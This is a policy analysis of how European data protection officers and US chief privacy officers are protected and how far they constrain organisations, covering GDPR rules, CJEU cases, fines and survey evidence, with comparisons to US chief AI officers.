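Confidence matters most for tools that employees can choose to ignore, such as an office chatbot. A benefits agency can order its caseworkers to use fraud-scoring software, and claimants have no say in whether it scores them. Reviewing the software may protect claimants, but it mostly slows the sponsor down. A CAIO who defends safeguards only as a way to speed adoption will find it hard to justify any that would delay or stop the software.

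## How does European law protect data protection officers?

European law gives the job of defending safeguards to an officer who has no duty to promote the technology. A data protection officer (DPO) has fewer formal powers than a US CAIO, who can refuse a waiver. But the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids an organisation from instructing its DPO on how to do the job or dismissing the DPO for doing it, and no OMB memorandum gives a CAIO the same protection.

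### Who must have a DPO

Article 37 of the GDPR requires public bodies to appoint a DPO, except for courts acting in their judicial role. Outside government, an organisation must appoint one if its core activities involve large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale use of sensitive data or criminal records. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of European regulators that has since become the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), issued the official guidance, *Guidelines on Data Protection Officers (‘DPOs’)* (2016). It explains that a hospital needs a DPO because it cannot treat people safely without health records, whereas paying staff is not a core activity for most organisations.

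The rule also covers contractors that handle data for someone else. The Working Party's examples of monitoring include scoring people to prevent fraud, so a company that ran the benefits agency's fraud software would probably need its own DPO.

Organisations that appoint a DPO voluntarily must follow all the same rules as those required to have one, as the EDPB's *Data Protection Officer* points out. A company that wants a privacy adviser without these obligations has to use another title. The Working Party gave the example of chief privacy officers, some of whom lack the resources or independence that the GDPR requires.

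Article 39 gives the DPO the task of advising on impact assessments, in addition to the general work of advising and monitoring. The DPO is not personally liable if the organisation breaks the law.

### Access, time and independence

Under Article 38, an organisation must involve its DPO "properly and in a timely manner" in every issue that concerns personal data. The Working Party took this to mean the earliest possible stage, and recommended inviting the DPO to regular meetings of senior and middle managers. In *Role of the Data Protection Officers in EU institutions* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates the EU's own institutions, suggests adding a box to project forms to confirm that someone has consulted the DPO. It also wants institutions to involve the DPO whenever an AI system processes personal data, and to explain to them how the system works.

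The organisation must also provide the necessary resources, but the GDPR sets no minimum. The EDPS gives the example of a part-time DPO who spends 10% of a 200-day working year, or 20 days, on the job. Attending the two annual meetings of the EU institutions' DPOs can take eight of those days, leaving 12 for everything else.

Managers may not instruct the DPO on how to do the job. According to the Working Party, this means they may not tell the DPO what result to reach, how to investigate a complaint, how to interpret the law or whether to consult the regulator. They also may not penalise the DPO for doing the job, and the Working Party counts delaying a promotion, or even threatening to, as a penalty. The ban on penalties is probably hard to enforce, since a DPO who misses a promotion will rarely have written proof of the reason.

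The DPO reports directly to the highest level of management. The head of the organisation does not have to be the DPO's line manager, but the EDPS says no one in between may approve the DPO's advice before it reaches top management. US CAIOs, by contrast, do not have to report to the agency head.

DPOs can also turn to a regulator. Their duty of confidentiality does not stop them from asking the supervisory authority for advice, and in the EU institutions they can raise a concern with the EDPS without telling their employer. CAIOs have no independent regulator to turn to. Still, a DPO who calls in the regulator must keep working with the colleagues involved. The EDPS recognises this problem and says it may be better for it to handle a complaint itself when the DPO fears repercussions.

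### Advice that management may overrule

Suppose a European benefits agency wants to buy the fraud-scoring software. Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. The agency must seek the DPO's advice during the assessment but remains responsible for it. The Working Party recommends asking the DPO whether an assessment is needed, which method and safeguards to use, and whether the assessment's conclusions, including whether to go ahead, comply with the law.

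If the DPO advises that the software collects more data than it needs and should not go live, the agency head can still launch it, because the GDPR gives the DPO no veto.

The Working Party recommends that an organisation that overrules its DPO explain why in writing in the impact assessment. It also recommends letting the DPO put any dissent to the highest level of management and to the people making the decision. The GDPR itself requires neither step, but an organisation that ignores these recommendations will find it harder to defend itself if the regulator investigates. M-25-21 neither requires nor recommends such an answer to a reviewer's concerns.

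The written reasons are a limited check. The GDPR does not require the agency to publish them, so claimants may never learn that the DPO objected. A manager can also write a weak justification and carry on.

The DPO has one way to take the decision away from the agency, which is to argue that the remaining risk is high and the agency must therefore consult the supervisory authority. Article 36 requires this consultation before the processing starts if the assessment shows that a high risk would remain despite the safeguards, and the authority can forbid the processing. But the agency decides what the assessment concludes, so it can avoid the consultation by concluding that its safeguards are good enough.

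The absence of a veto is partly deliberate. The EDPS argues that an institution cannot make its DPO responsible for compliance, because the DPO would then make decisions about the processing and have a conflict of interest. This is a convincing argument against a power to approve projects, since an officer who had approved the fraud software would be reluctant to find fault with it a year later. It is less convincing against a power only to refuse them, because an officer who can block a system does not choose its purpose. Such an officer might refuse too often, but would not be checking their own work.

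### Dismissal and the Leistritz case

The GDPR forbids organisations from dismissing DPOs for performing their tasks, but it does not protect their jobs in general. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained this distinction in *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022).

Leistritz, a German company, made an employee known in the judgment as LH its head of legal affairs in January 2018 and its DPO two weeks later. In July it gave her notice, saying it was restructuring and would outsource its legal advice and data protection work. German law gave LH more protection than the GDPR did. An employer required to have a DPO could dismiss them only for a reason serious enough to justify dismissal without notice, and the protection lasted for a year after they left the role. The lower courts held the dismissal invalid because restructuring was not such a reason.

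Germany's Federal Labour Court then asked the CJEU whether the GDPR allows national law to go this far. According to the CJEU, most German legal writers thought it did. A minority objected that such protection puts economic pressure on companies to keep their DPO for a long time.

The CJEU ruled that member states may protect DPOs more strongly than the GDPR does, even from dismissals unrelated to their work as DPO. It reasoned that the GDPR protects the DPO's independence, while general protection from dismissal belongs to social policy, where member states can set stricter rules. But national law may not undermine the GDPR, as it would if it forced an employer to keep a DPO who no longer had the necessary professional qualities or did not do the job as the GDPR requires.

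A DPO's job security therefore depends heavily on the country. Without the German rule, LH would probably have had to argue that the restructuring was a pretext for punishing her for her advice.

A later case confirmed that the GDPR by itself guarantees DPOs little. The University of Liechtenstein dismissed its DPO because it considered his second role, as a postdoctoral researcher, incompatible with the post, according to ECER's *E-5/25*, a Dutch government summary. The EFTA Court, which interprets the GDPR for Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, advised in *Rainer Silbernagl v Universität Liechtenstein* (2025) that national law may even let an employer dismiss a DPO without just cause, provided that the DPO is not dismissed for doing the job.

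In *Rules on termination of employment with a DPO need to be clarified* (2026), Mirosław Wróblewski, president of Poland's data protection authority (UODO), drew on the opinion to call for national rules that set out how the law protects a DPO from dismissal for doing the job. Poland has no specific protection beyond the GDPR, and UODO said that the GDPR's wording is hard to interpret in practice.

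### Second jobs and the X-FAB case

Article 38 lets a DPO hold another job if it does not create a conflict of interest. The CJEU set the test for such a conflict in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023).

FC had worked for X-FAB since 1993 and chaired its works council, the elected body that represents employees. In 2015 X-FAB and related companies made him their DPO. In December 2017 they removed him as DPO at the request of the data protection authority of the state of Thuringia. FC asked the German courts to declare that he was still DPO, and X-FAB argued that the two roles were incompatible. The lower courts sided with FC.

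The CJEU held that no second job is automatically incompatible with being a DPO. But an organisation may not give its DPO tasks that would lead the DPO to determine "the objectives and methods of processing personal data", because the DPO has to review these independently. National courts must apply this test case by case, considering the organisation's structure and internal policies. The CJEU added that a national law would undermine the GDPR if it prevented an employer from removing a DPO who could no longer be independent because of a conflict of interest.

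The Federal Labour Court then ruled in X-FAB's favour in June 2023. It held that chairing a works council is typically incompatible with being the DPO, because the council decides which personal data to request from the employer and how to use it.

A CIO would nearly always fail the X-FAB test. Suppose the benefits agency's CIO is also its DPO. The CIO proposes matching claims against bank records to predict fraud, which is an objective of processing. The CIO's office then determines the methods by picking the vendor and deciding which data the software uses, how long to keep it and who can see it. As DPO, the same person must judge whether each of these decisions is lawful and whether the agency needs so much data.

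A CIO who helps choose systems cannot easily claim that the fraud office chose the objective and the IT department merely carried it out, because the choice of a system usually settles what data it uses. That claim could hold in a small organisation where the CIO only keeps the network running. The Working Party lists the head of IT among the posts that typically conflict with the DPO role, along with the chief executive and the heads of marketing and human resources. The law firm Matheson, in *Two hats, many clashes*, gives chief operating officers and chief technology officers as common examples of conflicted DPOs. The EDPS extends the point to junior staff, since a part-time DPO who works in IT may have to assess a system they designed.

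Most of the US CAIOs who are also CIOs would therefore be ineligible to serve as DPOs. A full-time CAIO would also be ineligible, because the job is mainly to lead the agency's use of AI.

The conflict rule has the same drawback as a ban on dual-hatted CAIOs would, because it excludes most senior managers, the people colleagues find hardest to ignore. The DPO's direct access to top management under the GDPR is meant to make up for this.

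### Stronger protection in the EU's own institutions

The EU gives the DPOs of its own institutions and agencies more protection than it gives other DPOs. *Regulation (EU) 2018/1725* (2018) requires each institution to appoint its DPO for a renewable term of three to five years. The institution may dismiss the DPO early only if the DPO no longer meets the conditions for the job and the EDPS consents.

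On paper, an institution must show objective and proportionate grounds to get the EDPS's consent to dismiss a DPO, according to PPC Land's *EU watchdog tightens grip on data privacy officers with dismissal veto power*. Those grounds must be unrelated to the DPO's duties and must not undermine the DPO's independence. The EDPS says that restructuring, abolishing the post and "incompatibility with managerial preferences" are never valid grounds.

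| Reason for removing the DPO | GDPR alone | German law in the two cases | EU institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management disliked the DPO's advice | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Restructuring | Allowed if it is the real reason | Not a sufficient reason to end the DPO's employment, according to the lower courts in Leistritz | Forbidden |
| Conflict of interest | Allowed | Allowed in X-FAB, where the DPO kept his employment | Allowed as a last resort, with the EDPS's consent |
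| Serious misconduct unrelated to the DPO's tasks | Allowed | Allowed if it justifies dismissal without notice | Allowed with the EDPS's consent |

A fixed term protects the DPO until it is about to end, when a DPO who wants another term has a reason to avoid annoying the people who decide on it. The EDPS recommends five-year terms partly for this reason, and warns that DPOs on temporary contracts may see a link between their advice and their renewal. According to the European Central Bank's *The Data Protection Officer*, the bank gives its DPO a fixed-term contract of three to five years that cannot be made permanent, with an overall limit of ten years. The limit prevents indefinite renewal, but every DPO there will eventually need another job.

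In 2025 the European Defence Agency dismissed its DPO without the required consent of the EDPS. The agency had asked for consent, but when the EDPS requested more information, it did not reply by the deadline. It went on to appoint a successor for four years. In *Decision 55/2025 of the European Data Protection Supervisor* (2025), the EDPS found that the agency had broken the regulation and reprimanded it. The agency apologised and said it had no experience of the procedure.

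The decision did not restore the DPO to the post, impose a fine or settle whether the agency had good grounds for the dismissal, which the EDPS was examining in a separate case. The consent rule therefore did not stop the agency from removing its DPO, though it did lead to a public finding against the agency. The EDPS's guidance cites another decision from July 2025, about the dismissal of a DPO at the Committee of the Regions.

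### Fines for conflicted DPOs

National regulators have fined companies for giving the DPO job to someone with a conflict of interest. In April 2020 Belgium's data protection authority fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its DPO was also head of compliance, risk management and audit. The authority reasoned that a department head decides how the department uses personal data, so the DPO could not review that use independently.

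In September 2022 Berlin's data protection authority announced a €525,000 fine against a subsidiary of an e-commerce group. The subsidiary's DPO was also managing director of two other group companies that processed customer data for it, so the same person had to check the work of companies they ran. The authority had warned the subsidiary in 2021 and imposed the fine after finding that nothing had changed. The fine was not yet final when announced.

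Both fines were well below the legal maximum for breaking the rules on DPOs, which is €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Belgian fine was trivial for a company with annual revenue of more than €5 billion. The Berlin fine was more serious. It followed a warning, which suggests that regulators may first give a company a chance to replace a DPO who has a conflict of interest.

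Fines may do less to protect DPOs in government. The GDPR lets each member state decide whether regulators can fine public bodies, and Germany generally does not allow it. If a German benefits agency made its CIO the DPO, the regulator could still order it to appoint someone else but normally could not fine it.

### Attempts to loosen the rules

The UK kept the GDPR in domestic law after leaving the EU, and its Conservative government then tried to abolish the DPO. The government argued that some organisations struggled to find someone with enough skill and independence. Its Data Protection and Digital Information Bill would have replaced the DPO with a "senior responsible individual". Only public bodies and organisations doing high-risk processing would have had to appoint one.

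This individual had to belong to the organisation's senior management. The bill would have given the job to someone European regulators usually consider too conflicted to do it. One argument for the change was that a senior manager can get a project altered more easily than an adviser can. But that manager would also have been responsible for the organisation's results, and so would have had more reason to accept a risk.

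The bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 general election, and the Labour government did not revive the plan. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept the post of DPO but added a few words to the provision on which public bodies need one, as the current UK text of the section headed *Data protection officer* shows.

The EU's own reform is much milder on this point. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law proposed on 19 November 2025, would leave Articles 37 to 39 of the GDPR unchanged. The law firm William Fry, in *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals* (2025), described the package as an overhaul of significant parts of the EU's digital rules. In its proposal, reproduced by the Council of the EU in *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the Commission calls the GDPR amendments "targeted" and promises to preserve the same level of data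 protection.

The reform could still affect how often organisations have to consult their DPOs. According to iubenda's *EU Digital Omnibus GDPR changes*, the Commission proposed a single EU-wide list of the kinds of processing that need an impact assessment, to replace 27 national lists. Article 35 requires organisations to seek the DPO's advice only when they carry out an assessment. If the EU list is shorter than a country's current one, organisations there may seek that advice less often. The general duty to involve the DPO in data protection issues would remain, but it is vaguer and easier to neglect.

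In *DE's comments on GDPR/P2B*, submitted in March 2026, the German government asked for a way to exclude small and medium-sized companies, low-risk processing and some non-commercial activities from the GDPR altogether. Excluded companies would have no duty under the GDPR to appoint a DPO. Large public agencies that use AI to make decisions about people would probably see little change, because their processing is rarely low-risk.

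## Do data protection officers change what organisations do?

European DPOs seem to have some influence in most organisations that appoint one, but there is little evidence that they often stop a project. Most of the evidence comes from surveys in which DPOs or their employers describe their own conduct.

The legal rules leave room for two different kinds of DPO. One gives advice while a project is still easy to change, and colleagues take it because a regulator might later ask what the DPO said. At a benefits agency that wants fraud-scoring software, this DPO might get bank records removed from the specification before anyone signs a contract. The other kind supplies the paperwork for decisions that managers have already made, and would receive the agency's impact assessment a week before launch with the conclusion already filled in.

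### The 2023 investigation

The most extensive survey is in the EDPB's *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). Twenty-five data protection authorities contacted about 62,000 organisations and DPOs and received 17,490 completed questionnaires. Organisations sent in 15,108 of these and DPOs 2,382, so most answers come from employers, who had a reason to present themselves as compliant.

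| What the law requires | What respondents reported |
|---|---|
| Enough resources | 91% thought the DPO had enough where authorities questioned only private bodies, but 66% where they questioned only public bodies |
| No conflicting tasks | 17% said the DPO takes part in decisions on how to use personal data |
| No instructions on how to do the job | 14% said the DPO receives them |
| Direct reporting to top management | 17% said the organisation expects no such reports, and 45% said it expects one or two a year |
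| Involvement in all data protection issues | 23% said the organisation consults the DPO every time |

These figures are averages or medians of national percentages, so an authority that processed 10 answers counts as much as one that processed 10,257. Some authorities questioned a small number of bodies in formal investigations, while others sent a questionnaire to every registered DPO in their country. Answers about compliance were more favourable in the formal investigations, where respondents presumably had more to lose by admitting a fault.

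The gap between public and private bodies is the most relevant finding for government. DPOs in public bodies were also less likely than those in private ones to have a deputy (36% against 56%) or a budget (27% against 57%). One reason may be that some companies appoint a DPO by choice, and those companies are probably more willing to pay for one.

The European Data Protection Board called the results of its *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024) "encouraging" but added that too many DPOs still lacked proper conditions for the job. Up to 15 of the authorities involved reported likely conflicts of interest or risks to DPOs' independence.

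Ten authorities opened, planned or continued formal investigations as part of the exercise. Croatia's authority began 417 enforcement actions, and Greece's started proceedings against public bodies that had no DPO or did not cooperate. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, inspected public and private bodies. *The role and resources of the data protection officer* (2024), published by the CNIL, gives a positive overall assessment but reports some infringements and uneven resources. Such cases establish whether an organisation has a DPO and supports them properly, but rarely whether the DPO changed anything.

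### Is the advice followed?

Most DPOs think their employers listen to them. Of the DPOs who answered the European questionnaire, 47% said their organisation followed their opinions "very well" and another 38% said "well". Of the organisations that answered, 61% chose "very well". Some of the gap may come from organisations overrating themselves, but the two groups also come largely from different countries, because most authorities questioned either organisations or DPOs, not both.

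A French survey of 3,625 DPOs in early 2024 had a similar result. Of those who work in-house or are shared between organisations, 72% said their employers listened to and regularly followed their recommendations, according to *La dernière étude du ministère du Travail réalisée par l’AFPA* (2024), a press release from AFCDP, the French association of DPOs. Top management invited 62% of respondents to its discussions of the GDPR.

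These answers suggest DPOs have influence, but they don't show what the advice was. A DPO who asks for clearer wording in a privacy notice will probably get it, but one who advises against launching the fraud software may be overruled. DPOs who want to keep their colleagues' goodwill may also learn to give only the advice managers will accept, in which case a high rate of agreement would be a bad sign.

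Written reasons for rejecting a DPO's advice would be better evidence, because they show that the DPO objected and how management responded. But in the median country, only 35% of respondents said their organisation always recorded its reasons. Another 21% did not know or declined to answer. An organisation without such records may never have overruled its DPO, or may prefer not to leave evidence for the regulator.

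Surveys of serving DPOs also leave out people who have lost the job. No more than 4.35% of respondents in any country reported that a DPO had been punished or dismissed for doing the work, but most of those respondents were employers. *Il faut sauver le soldat DPO !* (Rasle, 2023) examines cases in which French organisations sidelined or dismissed their DPOs. These cases can't show how common such treatment is, but they confirm that the legal ban on punishing DPOs doesn't always prevent it.

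### Too little time

France has surveyed its DPOs five times since 2019. The number of DPOs registered there rose from 21,000 in 2019 to 34,440 in early 2024, and the share who combine the role with another job rose from 69% to 85%. Much of the growth was in small and medium-sized organisations, so established DPOs do not necessarily have less time for the role than before. A DPO there is now more likely to be someone in a small organisation who took on data protection as an extra task.

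The latest survey, CNIL's *Les DPO à l’heure de l’IA* (2026), surveyed 2,390 DPOs in November 2025. Of those working in-house or shared between organisations, 60% spent a quarter of their working time or less on the role. Across all respondents, 77% had no team and 66% had no budget. The CNIL considers the sample representative, with a 2% margin of error, but that margin is valid only for a random sample, and these respondents chose to answer an invitation sent to 38,000 DPOs. Those with the least time for the job were probably the least likely to reply, so conditions may be worse than these figures show.

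The survey team scored each DPO on time, experience, expertise, team, budget and organisation size, and sorted them into three groups. The results suggest both kinds of DPO exist, in different organisations.

| | Occasional DPOs | Middle group | Professional DPOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents | 32% | 52% | 16% |
| Have a budget | 4% | 35% | 93% |
| Have a team | 11% | 21% | 53% |
| Always or often involved in the organisation's AI projects | 43% | 58% | 72% |

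An occasional DPO with no budget and a few hours a week cannot follow a project from its first meeting, and will mostly see documents that other people send. A professional DPO has a much better chance of giving early advice. The size of the organisation may also explain some of the difference in involvement, because large organisations are more likely to have formal steps for approving projects that can bring in the DPO automatically.

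### Assessments with the conclusion already decided

The strongest evidence that DPOs produce paperwork comes from noyb, a group that campaigns for stricter enforcement of privacy law. Its *Evidence-based GDPR Optimisation* (2026) reports a July 2025 survey of DPOs, consultants and other privacy professionals. Of those working for organisations that decide how to use personal data, 82% said that current risk assessments lead to a predefined outcome. Respondents also thought that impact assessments took a lot of work and gave people only limited protection.

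The way noyb found its respondents may have biased the result. It advertised the survey on social media and in a newsletter with more than 13,000 business subscribers. DPOs who follow an advocacy group are probably more critical of companies than the average DPO, and a frustrated DPO has more reason to fill in a long questionnaire. noyb received responses from 1,190 people and kept 510, excluding those who answered less than three quarters of the questions or whose employers were not subject to the GDPR. Most of the 510 worked in organisations with at least 500 employees, and Ireland, Denmark and Germany were over-represented.

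Still, 82% is a high figure, and these respondents had little to gain by describing part of their own work as a formality. They rated the DPO's role as rather useful, but noyb discounted that answer because most of them were DPOs.

noyb concluded that risk assessments are not a genuine way to stop overly risky uses of data. That may be right about stopping them, but a DPO can still change a project whose launch is certain. Suppose the head of the benefits agency has already promised the minister that the fraud software will go live in June. The assessment will then conclude that it can go live in June. The DPO may nevertheless get the agency to delete postcodes, keep the scores for one year instead of ten, and have a caseworker check each flag. All three would count as constraint, and the DPO could still truthfully tell noyb that the outcome was predefined.

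Another problem is that some DPOs carry out the data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) they are supposed only to advise on. In the median country of the 2023 investigation, 33% of respondents said the DPO drafts or carries out these assessments. *Changes in Conducting Data Protection Risk Assessment and After GDPR implementation* (2023), an interview study, quotes a consultant who complained that colleagues outside data protection still thought "It's for you to do the DPIA". A DPO who writes the assessment can influence its wording, but then nobody independent is left to criticise it, and the project team avoids having to think about the risks.

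Other DPOs have the opposite problem of being involved too little. In an earlier investigation of public bodies' use of cloud services, the EDPB found that in most cases the DPO was not closely involved in the impact assessment.

Academic work helps explain why the role varies so much. Ciclosi and Massacci, in *The Data Protection Officer, an ubiquitous role nobody really knows* (2022), place the DPO between the people who audit a company's compliance and those who advise its management. They describe how DPOs handle everyday situations but do not measure how often the advice succeeds. In *Understanding the Implementation of Technical Measures in the Process of Data Privacy* (2022), another interview study, one interviewee called DPOs "de facto go-betweens", and another considered the DPO more a legal person than a technical one. A DPO with legal training may spot that the fraud software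 has no lawful basis but miss that a harmless-looking variable stands in for ethnicity. To catch that, the DPO would need help from engineers, who may have built the system.

### The Dutch tax authority's fraud list

The Dutch Tax Administration asked its DPO too late about FSV, a list of people it suspected of fraud, which it kept from 2013 until February 2020. The Dutch data protection authority later found that the agency had no legal basis for the list, that some of the information on it was wrong or out of date, and that the agency had kept it for too long. In April 2022 the authority fined the agency €3.7 million.

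The authority also found that the Tax Administration had waited more than a year before asking its DPO for advice on the impact assessment. It attributed €450,000 of the fine, about 12%, to that delay.

The list was already several years old when the GDPR took effect in 2018, so the DPO could not have used the regulation to object to its creation. Earlier advice could still have led the agency to end the list sooner or correct its entries. The agency had a DPO, but for more than a year nobody asked for the DPO's opinion on the assessment, so the post made no difference to it.

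The fine came two years after the agency had switched the list off, too late to help the people on it. It may help other DPOs, who can now cite it to managers reluctant to involve them. But according to the EDPB, the Dutch authority had mostly treated the DPO's position as an aggravating circumstance or a secondary finding in its fines, and this fine was the prime example. At the time of the EDPB's report, the authority had issued no decision about a DPO's position alone. A manager who sidelines the DPO therefore runs a fairly small risk if the project causes no scandal.

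### Help from the regulator

Other authorities have acted more directly. The Belgian authority issued eight decisions on the role of the DPO between April 2020 and August 2023, and the Polish authority fined an organisation partly for failing to involve its DPO. The Czech authority audited national ministries and found that the foreign ministry had broken the rules on involving and supporting its DPO. Mild pressure can also work. In 2022 the Slovenian authority found that roughly 520 public bodies had not told it who their DPO was. They corrected this without sanctions, though registering a DPO is much easier than accepting the DPO's objections.

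Privacy professionals think fines matter most. In a survey cited in noyb's *Data Protection Day*, 67.4% said that a decision against their own company that included a fine would push its leaders towards compliance. Nearly as many, 61.5%, said the same of fines against other organisations. If they are right, a regulator can strengthen thousands of DPOs by fining a few of their employers. Because noyb campaigns for more fines, its followers may be more likely than most to think fines work.

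The threat of a fine is often remote, however. noyb calculated that only 1.3% of cases before EU data protection authorities end in a fine. Those cases include minor and unfounded complaints, so the figure is not the chance that a serious violation will be punished. But a manager deciding whether to ignore the DPO will probably see that most cases end without a fine. The DPO of a government agency has even less to threaten with where national law does not allow fines against public bodies.

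### Do DPOs prevent breaches and fines?

The CNIL's *What are the economic benefits of having a DPO for a company?* (2025) uses the 2024 survey of 3,625 DPOs and interviews with ten DPOs put forward by their professional association. DPOs in larger companies, and in companies that saw compliance as an opportunity, were more likely to say they could prevent fines and data breaches. The CNIL concluded that a DPO can be a profitable investment.

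That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The survey recorded what DPOs believed they had prevented, not how many breaches or fines their companies had. It also included no companies without a DPO. The CNIL used principal component analysis, which condenses answers that tend to occur together into a few dimensions, here company size and attitude to compliance. The method does not hold other factors constant, so it cannot separate cause from effect. A company that cares about privacy will probably give its DPO more time and spend more on security, so it might have few breaches even with a weak DPO.

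A causal study would need a better comparison. German law, for example, requires companies to appoint a DPO once enough of their staff handle personal data, so researchers could compare complaints against companies just above and just below that threshold. Counts of reported breaches would be harder to interpret, because a good DPO may find and report incidents that would otherwise go unnoticed.

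Some DPOs interviewed by the CNIL did describe concrete changes. One said that after training on phishing, the share of staff who clicked on suspicious links fell from 21% to 5%. Another said that complying with the GDPR had saved €400,000 in server costs because the company kept less data. If that account is accurate, keeping less data was a real limit on the company's conduct, but it also saved money, so the DPO probably met little resistance. These examples show that DPOs can change routine practices, but not that they can block something their employers badly want.

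### DPOs and AI projects

AI gives DPOs more chances to intervene early, since many organisations are still deciding how to use it. In the CNIL survey of November 2025, 70% of the organisations used AI or planned to. Of the DPOs in those organisations, 58% said they were always or often involved in AI projects, and 42% said they were involved from beginning to end. A third of these DPOs had already identified high risks to people's rights.

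Public bodies did worse here too. Of their DPOs, 52% were always or often involved, compared with 62% in the private sector, and 48% said it was difficult to get involved early enough, compared with 34%. Public bodies might use AI to decide who gets a benefit or whom to investigate. A DPO who gets involved after the agency has signed the contract can still ask for conditions, but changing the supplier or the purpose will be expensive.

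Many DPOs also lack the knowledge to question an AI system closely. Only 15% had taken any training on AI. One in five did not know exactly what data their organisation used to train or run its AI systems, and 44% complained of poor documentation. Because organisations buy most of their AI from suppliers, the DPO often depends on the supplier's description.

Even so, the job is expanding. The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, does not mention DPOs, but 55% of those surveyed said compliance with it was already part of their job. Only 27% thought they knew the act well, but 71% wanted DPOs to monitor compliance with it. Marie-Laure Denis, the CNIL's president, wrote that others in the profession feared the extra work would dilute their main responsibility, because the GDPR already gave them plenty to do.

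Whether the new work strengthens DPOs depends on what they are asked to do. Monitoring AI compliance would extend their existing role and let them examine systems that use no personal data. Running AI projects could create a conflict of interest. In organisations that had or were writing an AI strategy, 39% of DPOs named the DPO or the data protection team among those mainly responsible for overseeing and governing AI projects, close behind the head of IT at 44%. If that responsibility means choosing the systems and their data, the DPO will fail the X-FAB test for such conflicts, as a US CAIO would.

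## Have chief privacy officers constrained companies and agencies?

A US company can give its chief privacy officer (CPO) as much or as little power as it likes, and CPOs have no protection comparable to what the GDPR gives DPOs. Some have still changed how their companies use personal data, while others seem mostly to have produced documents. Congress has written the privacy officer's duties into law at a few federal agencies. These officers are the closest US parallel to CAIOs, because they also work for the agency head whose projects they examine.

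### Influence under a vague law

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known case that CPOs matter. *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011) presented the first sustained study since 1994 of how companies manage privacy. They interviewed CPOs whose peers had identified them as industry leaders, and found that these officers had more influence than US privacy law as written would suggest. Bamberger and Mulligan largely agreed with critics who called the written law weak, incomplete and confusing.

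Part of their explanation was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices "unfair or deceptive" business practices. That phrase doesn't tell a company which data it may collect or how long it may keep them. Executives therefore had to predict what the commission would object to next, so they needed a CPO who followed its cases. Fear of scandal had a similar effect. A company could obey every written rule and still lose customers after a bad news story, so executives wanted someone to warn them when a product was likely to upset people.

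Suppose the company that makes the benefits agency's fraud-scoring software wants to reuse claimants' records to sell credit scores. If the law listed the permitted uses, a junior lawyer could check the list. But if the law is a general ban on unfair practices, the executives need a judgement about how regulators and the public would react. A CPO who can point to a competitor that got into trouble for something similar has a good chance of stopping the plan.

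CPOs also took many of their standards from each other. In *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008), Bamberger and Mulligan reported from their company interviews that officers routinely cited peers and professional associations as sources for their company's approach. The officers also stressed the value of putting privacy staff inside each business unit, where they would hear about projects early. Bamberger and Mulligan's 2011 article, *New Governance, Chief Privacy Officers, and the Corporate Management of Information Privacy*, connected the findings to a wider debate about flexible regulation and how it affects decisions inside companies.

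Bamberger and Mulligan later extended the research to Germany, France, Spain and the UK. They told the law professor Daniel Solove that they had also interviewed regulators, as well as engineers and other staff at the privacy officers' companies. In *Privacy on the Ground*, they found the strongest practices in the United States and Germany, while companies in France and Spain, which had more detailed rules, tended to focus on compliance processes. They inferred that detailed rules can reduce a privacy officer's job to filling in forms. But German law had required many companies to have a data protection officer since the 1970s, so German officers may have been influential because the post was well established rather than because the rules were vague.

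### Symbolic compliance

Ari Waldman, a law professor and sociologist, reached a much gloomier conclusion than Bamberger and Mulligan. Waldman (2018) argued that a CPO's views affect a product only if they reach the engineers who design it. The engineers he interviewed had a narrow idea of privacy and barely considered it in their design work.

Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, used interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and executives of companies that sell compliance products, along with product demonstrations and industry webinars. Waldman concluded that companies practiced symbolic compliance, in which training courses, audits, paper trails and other visible signs of obeying the law take the place of protecting people's privacy.

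Waldman explained this with the theory of legal endogeneity, which describes how organisations come to define the law that is supposed to govern them. A legislature passes a vague rule, and companies respond by appointing officers and writing procedures. Managers then treat the procedures as proof that the company complies. Eventually regulators and judges do too, so a company can satisfy the law just by having the paperwork. They accept the procedures because it is much easier to check whether a company has an impact assessment than whether its product is fair.

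At the maker of the fraud-scoring software, this might mean an online form with a box for "data minimised". An engineer ticks the box and the compliance dashboard turns green, but nobody asks why the software uses postcodes. The CPO can then tell customers that every product goes through a privacy review, which helps sell the software.

Waldman's book *Industry Unbound* (2021) examines why companies with well-meaning and well-trained privacy staff keep producing invasive products. It draws on 125 interviews and, according to a review in the online legal journal Jotwell, describes companies limiting the influence of their privacy staff and redirecting their work towards collecting more data. Waldman notes in the book that technology companies have spent millions of dollars and hired thousands of privacy professionals, lawyers and DPOs. In *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* (2022), Waldman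 argued that each such appointment signals to the rest of the industry that hiring a CPO is what privacy law requires.

Solove interviewed Waldman for the TeachPrivacy blog and agreed that privacy law and compliance have significant shortcomings, but still thought many company privacy programmes were generally a good thing.

### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of interviewees probably explains much of the disagreement. Privacy professionals would be unlikely to name a powerless colleague as an industry leader, so Bamberger and Mulligan mostly interviewed officers who had succeeded. Their interviews can show what a well-placed CPO can do, but not how common such officers are. They also interviewed engineers from the same companies, which let them check what the CPOs said about themselves but didn't make the companies more typical.

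Waldman's approach can instead understate the CPO's influence. An engineer may never hear about a project that the CPO stopped before it reached the design team, and may not realize that some product requirements came from the CPO. Engineers who are unhappy with their employer may also be more willing to talk to a researcher.

The two projects also differed in timing and in what they measured. Bamberger and Mulligan had a first manuscript on companies by 2007, when the CPO role was still fairly new, while Waldman's work came after an industry selling compliance software had developed. Bamberger and Mulligan looked mainly at the officers' standing and at how far privacy had become part of company decisions. Waldman looked at whether privacy made it into the product, which is closer to the test of constraint used for CAIOs. But neither project counted how many products changed or failed to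 launch because of a CPO.

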